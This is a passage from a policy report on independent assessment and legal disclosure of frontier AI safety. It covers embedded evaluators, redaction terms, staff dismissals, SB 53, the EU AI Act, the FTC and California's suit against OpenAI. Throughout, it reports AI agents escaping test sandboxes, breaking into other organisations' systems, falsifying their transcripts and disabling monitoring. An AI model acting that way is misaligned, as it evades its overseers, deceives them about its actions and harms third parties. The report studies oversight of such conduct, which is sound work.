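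METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company could veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed the company's approval to publish at all.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The companies had also privately told METR about incidents of agent misbehavior that no outsider could have found by testing the models.

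Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left.

Letting companies withdraw silently can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose an assessor studies 20 companies and finds serious problems at six, and three of those six withdraw. Readers would see problems at three companies out of 17, or about 18%, when the true share was 30%. But some companies might never have joined without the option to withdraw. METR says it offered this option partly because it needs good working relationships with companies.

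The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR didn't mark where they had been. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its own risk reports, which requires it to disclose every redaction.

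METR also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out a claim. But METR lists the practice among the effects of its need for good relations with companies, which suggests that it may have scrutinised unflattering claims harder than flattering ones.

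METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to the public than the omitted claims were. A customer or legislator who reads the report can't easily tell which company had the weakest safeguards, and no company has to worry about being ranked last.

A reader commented beneath METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. After the Hugging Face breach, AI companies had more reason to want an outsider to vouch for them.

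### The September pledges

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for limits on the pace of AI development and promised, as a first step, to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic made the pledge first, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, treats such access as covering a company's internal systems, staff and documents.

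Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model is not enough. Tests shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so it would not have had a pre-release test at all. Apollo adds that many risks depend on company procedures, including whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings.

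Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the idea, but the record of the breach supports its argument. OpenAI's staff had seen agents escaping their restrictions weeks earlier, and someone working in the building with access to incident reports might well have learned of it.

Embedding can also protect a company's secrets better. GovAI argues that it allows deeper access under stronger security controls. For example, an assessor who reads training records on the company's own computer doesn't need to take a copy.

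The phrase "employee-like" is vague because employees' access varies, and a recruiter and a researcher who trains models may have almost none in common. GovAI therefore listed seven matters for companies and evaluators to settle, including how long an assessment lasts, how evaluators gather information and where they can take a complaint. It recommended that companies start immediately and let the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It wanted the assessments to cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

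Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, that the pledges "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions. Apollo proposed that each assessment start from a company's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute.

OpenAI had already set out its preferences on 22 September, when it named four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. That is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but if assessors find that a company has overstated its safeguards, a delay mostly helps the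 company.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let in outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. All four assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice if they misbehaved. The assessments aren't designed to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network.

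Apollo has the broadest question. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. Apollo will test four claims, listed in OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
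3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI chose the run and agreed what access METR would have, but within those limits METR decides what to look for and how. Outside researchers have also tested how well AI companies monitor their own agents, with mixed results, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another such test by METR.

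Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. This could help fill the gap in independent review that the Future of Life Institute found, at least for alignment tests.

Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps OpenAI debug training is not in a good position to judge the result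 for the public.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Like METR, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

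If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. METR described no such route in the Hugging Face investigation.

Transluce controls the content of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The committee will get the complete findings.

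The second restriction is more serious because it covers the models that the public knows least about. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, OpenAI and a board committee would know, but readers of the public report would not. The same rule would cover a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI might reasonably want to keep competitors from learning what an unreleased model can do, but the public report could often describe a failed safety test without giving the model's name or scores.

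Apollo's agreement has a better rule on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Much of the unfavourable evidence will also be confidential, so outsiders may not be able to tell why OpenAI wanted something removed, as with Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

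### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI says the assessors are getting what they need for each assessment. In its announcement, it listed model versions from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described this as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

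Critics compared the terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. NPR also published OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

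The critics are right that the access falls short of the pledge's wording. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, and notes that its announcement refers to the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. But he also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

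Starting with a small pilot two months after making a promise doesn't necessarily break it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. The later agreement will be much better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the first one.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might leave Apollo without a definitive answer.

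If Meinke's description is accurate, some of Apollo's four claims will be very hard to confirm. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute this claim, and Apollo might find one even in a small set of records. But to support the claim, Apollo would need records of many models doing many kinds of work, because finding no attempts with narrow access would be little evidence about the rest of the company.

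The public learned of this dispute less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, which supports the right to describe limits openly. In METR's pilot with four companies, a company unhappy with the assessment could have left without the public hearing about it.

### Interviews with staff

Employees can tell an assessor what to look for. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. An assessor with a large archive of training records may not know that a week of them is missing or that a particular monitor often fails, while the people who work with these systems may have complained about these problems for months.

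Under Apollo's terms, its team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

Such requests help when the assessor already knows whom to ask. Suppose five of a company's 500 researchers know about a serious problem, and an assessor picks 15 researchers at random to interview. The chance that at least one of the five is among them is

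1 − (485/500 × 484/499 × 483/498 × 482/497 × 481/496) ≈ 14%

The company could raise the chance by putting the right people on the list, or reduce it to zero by leaving them off, perhaps without knowing there was a problem. It would be much more effective if one of the five came to the assessor. But an OpenAI employee who does that has to expect the company to find out before they can say much.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects readers from rumours, and employees can be wrong about their own company. In 2025, Anthropic itself first gave METR a wrong answer about how it had trained a model. Still, the rule makes reassuring remarks easier to publish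 than alarming ones, which OpenAI has less reason to confirm.

The lack of Slack access also matters because messages would show what employees said to each other when they weren't speaking to an outsider. A company has some good reasons to refuse, since the messages also contain private matters, legal advice and commercial plans unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest using an AI system to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. An assessor could then ask, for instance, whether anyone had discussed switching off a monitor, without reading everyone's messages. The assessor would need a way to check the answers, especially if the company supplied the system.

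### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team six weeks before it announced the embedded assessors. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

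OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust their work required. It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its information-handling policies. It didn't disclose what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR," and that talking to METR had been part of the job. Wang says OpenAI gave the reason as access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it once it was no longer necessary, but the department hadn't.

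In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, a subject on which it had published an article. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also worried that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

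The public evidence doesn't show whether Korbak's or OpenAI's account is right, and the two may be partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator could still break a rule about how to share a document, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly because it disliked what the investigator had learned. Outsiders could judge the dispute better if OpenAI published the rule and described the breach in general terms, though companies often have legal reasons to say little about employment disputes.

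The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors, whichever side is right. A researcher who answers an assessor's question has to decide on the spot how much detail to give. If a colleague with the same task has just lost their job for reasons nobody will state precisely, the safest course is to give a short answer or refer the question to a lawyer. The assessor may then record a gap instead of a finding. This could also weaken METR's assurance checklists, which depend on candid answers from insiders.

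OpenAI kept working with METR and signed up for a new assessment in November. The other concern in the letter, about access, is closer to what happened, but no public evidence connects the restrictions on interviews with the dismissals. A list of approved employees might even protect the people on it, since they can show that the company permitted them to talk, but it offers no protection to a worried employee who isn't on it.

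### AI Assurance Levels

These agreements differ so much that a reader learns very little from the words "independently assessed". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They use "audit" to mean checking a company's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, and comparing its practices with relevant standards.

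At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches best practice at the time of the proposal, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

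METR's pilot with the four companies had some features of AAL-2, since it covered whole companies and used a lot of private information. But it relied on the companies' statements on matters such as how they trained their models. Apollo's assessment would be closer to AAL-1 if it covers only part of one model's training, however much its staff can see there. If Apollo's report stated its AAL, readers could quickly see that it wasn't an assessment of the whole company.

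Several of the proposal's other recommendations address faults in the present terms. Standardised terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and could rule out silent exits. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change an audit's scope when something unexpected came up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. This would help in cases like that of Anthropic's report, where the company's models had already changed by the time METR gave its verdict.

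Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the industry. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already cover both. A harder problem is that assessors are currently penalised mainly for being too harsh, since a company they offend may not invite them back. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then also have something to lose by being too lenient.

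The public wouldn't necessarily see more evidence at higher levels. The full audit report would go to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, though they would have better reasons to. It is also unclear whether employees would be safer. The proposal recommends interviews with staff and legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, but that protection would help someone in Korbak's position only if it also covered people who answer the auditor's questions.

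The proposal's many contributors, not all of whom endorse all of it, include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations would gain work and influence if companies adopted the proposal. That interest may make their staff too optimistic about what audits can achieve, but they also know from experience which terms hinder audits.

The scale would have little effect on a company that refused an audit altogether. Brundage and colleagues would encourage companies to accept audits partly through insurance and government purchasing, for example by making audits a condition of selling AI to public bodies. That condition would put pressure on companies that want government contracts, but much less on a developer that uses its most dangerous model only for its own research.

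## Disclosure required by laws, subpoenas and lawsuits

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some safety information, even if they refuse audits. Investigators in the United States and Europe have used other legal powers to ask for more. Most of this information goes to officials in confidence, so the public has learned very little from it. The main exception is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

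### Three sets of rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is largely a copy of it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and both put extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

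The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's safety requirements. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must comply with the Act in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

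| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Full report to the EU AI Office, public summary only where the risk calls for it |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
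| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| What the public sees of them | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 | Anonymised annual totals from 2028 | No duty to publish |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

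Under both American laws, a system card that includes the required summaries counts as the public report, so companies must now disclose part of what they used to volunteer. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must report incidents too.

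New York's penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators greatly reduced them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### What counts as an incident

The American laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
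2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

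KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded in July that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason rules out most of the law's list of reportable incidents. The second is less certain, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified their transcripts, which makes the breach look closer to the fourth kind of incident on the list. California would still have to show that the falsification demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

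OpenAI may have reported the breach to the state anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to get a copy.

A model's capability does not count as any of the four kinds of incident. A company that discovers that a model can design a biological weapon has no incident to report if nobody has used the model to do so. The finding should appear in the company's risk assessments, but the law requires only a summary of those.

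The European code covers more, giving signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

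By 4 July, OpenAI's responders knew that someone had taken over an internal server that test agents had already been misusing. If that counted as a serious breach, the company would have had to tell the AI Office within five days, by 9 July, which was two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The takeover probably didn't count, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released.

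### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others. Giving it to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore run a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

The law separately requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's rule is the same, except that the state must approve any schedule other than quarterly. Both states keep the summaries confidential. Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports that cover some of its internal models, but a competitor that publishes nothing on the subject can comply fully by sending its summaries to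 the state.

A company that hasn't assessed its internal risks has nothing to summarise. It can't skip the assessment, because its published safety framework must describe how it assesses those risks, and breaking the framework is a violation. But the company writes the framework, so it decides how thorough the assessment has to be.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger, they can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.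 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These provisions don't include outside assessors among the people an employee can safely tell. A researcher who gave METR a worrying document couldn't rely on the provisions, though giving the same document to the attorney general might be protected. The employees who know most about a problem may therefore have no legal protection when they talk to the technical experts who could understand it. This gap matters after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whichever account of that dispute is right.

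New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster notes. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. It's unclear how much that would help someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

### Europe's powers and its questions to two companies

The European Commission has stronger powers to investigate AI models than either American state law provides. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

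The Commission may ask for any information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* gives the wording, under which the AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A company that doesn't answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

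Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and request source code for testing. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex lets it set minimum requirements for how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle. These minimums matter because a slow connection would limit how many attempts a tester could make, and some dangerous abilities appear only after hundreds of attempts. In principle, these experts could have an outsider's motive and much of an insider's access.

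The Commission apparently began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said in October. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

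No part of either company's answers is public yet. Both had already disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, which gave the Commission specific incidents to ask about. Meta admitted a similar break-in in August, but the reports don't name it among the companies questioned.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.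 Axios attributed these details to a person familiar with the investigation.

The marketing materials matter because the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices. It doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous if it can show that a company's safety claims to customers contradicted its own records. This makes the FTC a useful check on false reassurance, but poorly suited to finding a danger that the company hasn't noticed.

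*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. Testimony can reveal more than documents can, because an investigator can immediately follow up on a vague answer. In METR's 2025 review, a follow-up question led Anthropic to correct a wrong answer about its training. But executives may not know the details. At OpenAI, on-call staff and a team well below the company's leadership saw the early warnings of the Hugging Face breach.

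Axios's source also said that the FTC would send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include assessors such as METR, a company might become more reluctant to show them anything it wouldn't want the government to read.

The subpoenas and demands for testimony have not yet made any new safety information public. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may not learn much for a long time, or ever if the investigation ends without one.

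### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that it ignored warning signs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, according to the complaint, and that it had publicly disclosed 27.

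In July, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and thought nobody in the California or federal government could answer. By November, the state had a partial answer for one company.

OpenAI had evidently already found these incidents, so the gap is in R, the chance that a finder reports a finding. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's R for these incidents was at most 27/80, or about 34%, for disclosure to the public. It was much higher for disclosure to a state investigator. Both numbers are available in few other cases, because outsiders rarely learn how many incidents a company knows about.

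The figures come from one side in a lawsuit, though, and Bonta has a reason to count generously. The public doesn't know what the other 53 or more incidents were. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have, and OpenAI may have thought 27 covered everything important. Losing control of an agent in a test is also different from discovering that it has a dangerous ability, though the Hugging Face breach involved both.

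It's also unclear how much the legal threat contributed. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, 47 days before suing the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the office to share information. OpenAI may therefore have given the number voluntarily. But it had not given the number to the public, and a company is likely to be more forthcoming with an office that can subpoena it.

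Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the breach. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, since Anthropic and Meta both had models break into other organisations and nobody has published a comparable count for either company.

Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 53 undisclosed incidents, the penalty would be 53 × 2 × $2,500, or $265,000. If it counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from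 the alleged violations, and he wants court orders that would change how it operates.

Other states have asked OpenAI for transparency and accountability after the breach. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the request, which came from a group of 15 states. No answer from OpenAI is public yet.

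### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, sets deadlines but is not legally binding. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

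The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before the standards exist. An auditor with a good contract might adapt easily, but a company could agree to a narrow assignment in December and say in February that the contract doesn't cover the new standards.

Because the commitments are voluntary, missing a deadline is not itself illegal. It would still embarrass the company, and perhaps annoy a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. A public promise can also gain legal force indirectly. If a company tells customers that independent auditors check its safety, but the auditors see almost nothing, the FTC or a state could call the statement deceptive. Bonta makes a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier promises on safety and security.

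The Accord has not yet produced any public audit findings. Its auditors may work inside the company, so they could eventually learn more than California's emergency office learns from a summary. But if the company can limit what they examine or publish, the Accord will be closer to invited assessment than to compelled disclosure.

### Silence and falsehood

The clearest advantage of a law is that companies can't quietly withdraw from it, as the four AI companies in METR's pilot could. A large developer can escape SB 53 only if it no longer qualifies as a large developer or if federal law overrides the statute.

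The laws also make redactions easier to check later. A company that removes something from a required public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Under SB 53, an attorney general who suspected that a company had hidden a bad result could look for that text. In METR's pilot, by contrast, some redactions left no sign that anything had been removed.

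The ban on misleading statements could improve the wording of safety reports, though its good-faith exception is open to dispute. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress would be a hard case, because it was a fair best guess but left out the company's private doubts. A court would first have to decide whether the statement was about catastrophic risk or compliance with the legally required framework. No authority is publicly known to have challenged the statement.

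American fines are a weaker threat than European ones. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can face it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million, which would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business. If an American case became public, the bad publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

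### Complying without revealing much

A company can obey these laws and still reveal little. SB 53 requires public summaries of risk assessments, but not the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. A card with the faults Chaudhury found in most safety claims might comply. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach", and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found only partial or vague alignment with the principles it used for comparison.

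Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. It is much easier to tell when a company has broken the promise "we will pause training if a model reaches this score" than the promise "we will consider appropriate measures". KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition could explain this at least as well as fear of legal penalties.

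Lawyers will probably draft the answers to any legal demand, and they have good reason to answer only the question asked. OpenAI's July statement was narrow in this way. It was accurate about which models had attacked Hugging Face but left out the relative of Astra that had attacked OpenAI itself. Investigators who receive thousands of pages of such statements need to know enough to notice what is missing.

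Many of these agencies are still hiring. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general's new enforcement unit was also recruiting. In its announcement about the Hugging Face breach, Pennsylvania wrote that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, when the model had in fact escaped from a test. California sends incident reports to an emergency agency, which has no power under SB 53 to test a model. The Commission can hire independent experts, but nobody has published what any of them found.

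Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether these offices are doing well. California's legislators had a sensible reason for it, since an incident report could describe a security hole that the company hasn't fixed. But a report stays exempt from public records requests even after the hole is fixed. The first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised totals. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether little went wrong or the definition of an incident excluded almost everything that did. New York's office may be able to do better, because it can require more publication without a new law.

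Forcing companies to disclose information may also discourage them from testing, or from publishing what they find, if the results can be used against them. Bonta's suit gives them some reason to worry. As Boone notes, it cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might reasonably advise another company not to publish similar work.

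The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 offers no similar assurance and does not stop the attorney general from using a company's incident report in court.

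## Why companies report or withhold bad news

If California's complaint is right, OpenAI told the public about at most a third of the escapes it knew of. Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether a firm will admit what is wrong with its product when no law requires it to. They first concluded that it will admit everything, but that conclusion depends on assumptions that mostly fail for AI companies. Each failed assumption gives a company a different way to keep quiet.

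### How silence unravels

Suppose five firms sell products worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. Each firm knows what its own product is worth and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five values but can't tell which product has which value.

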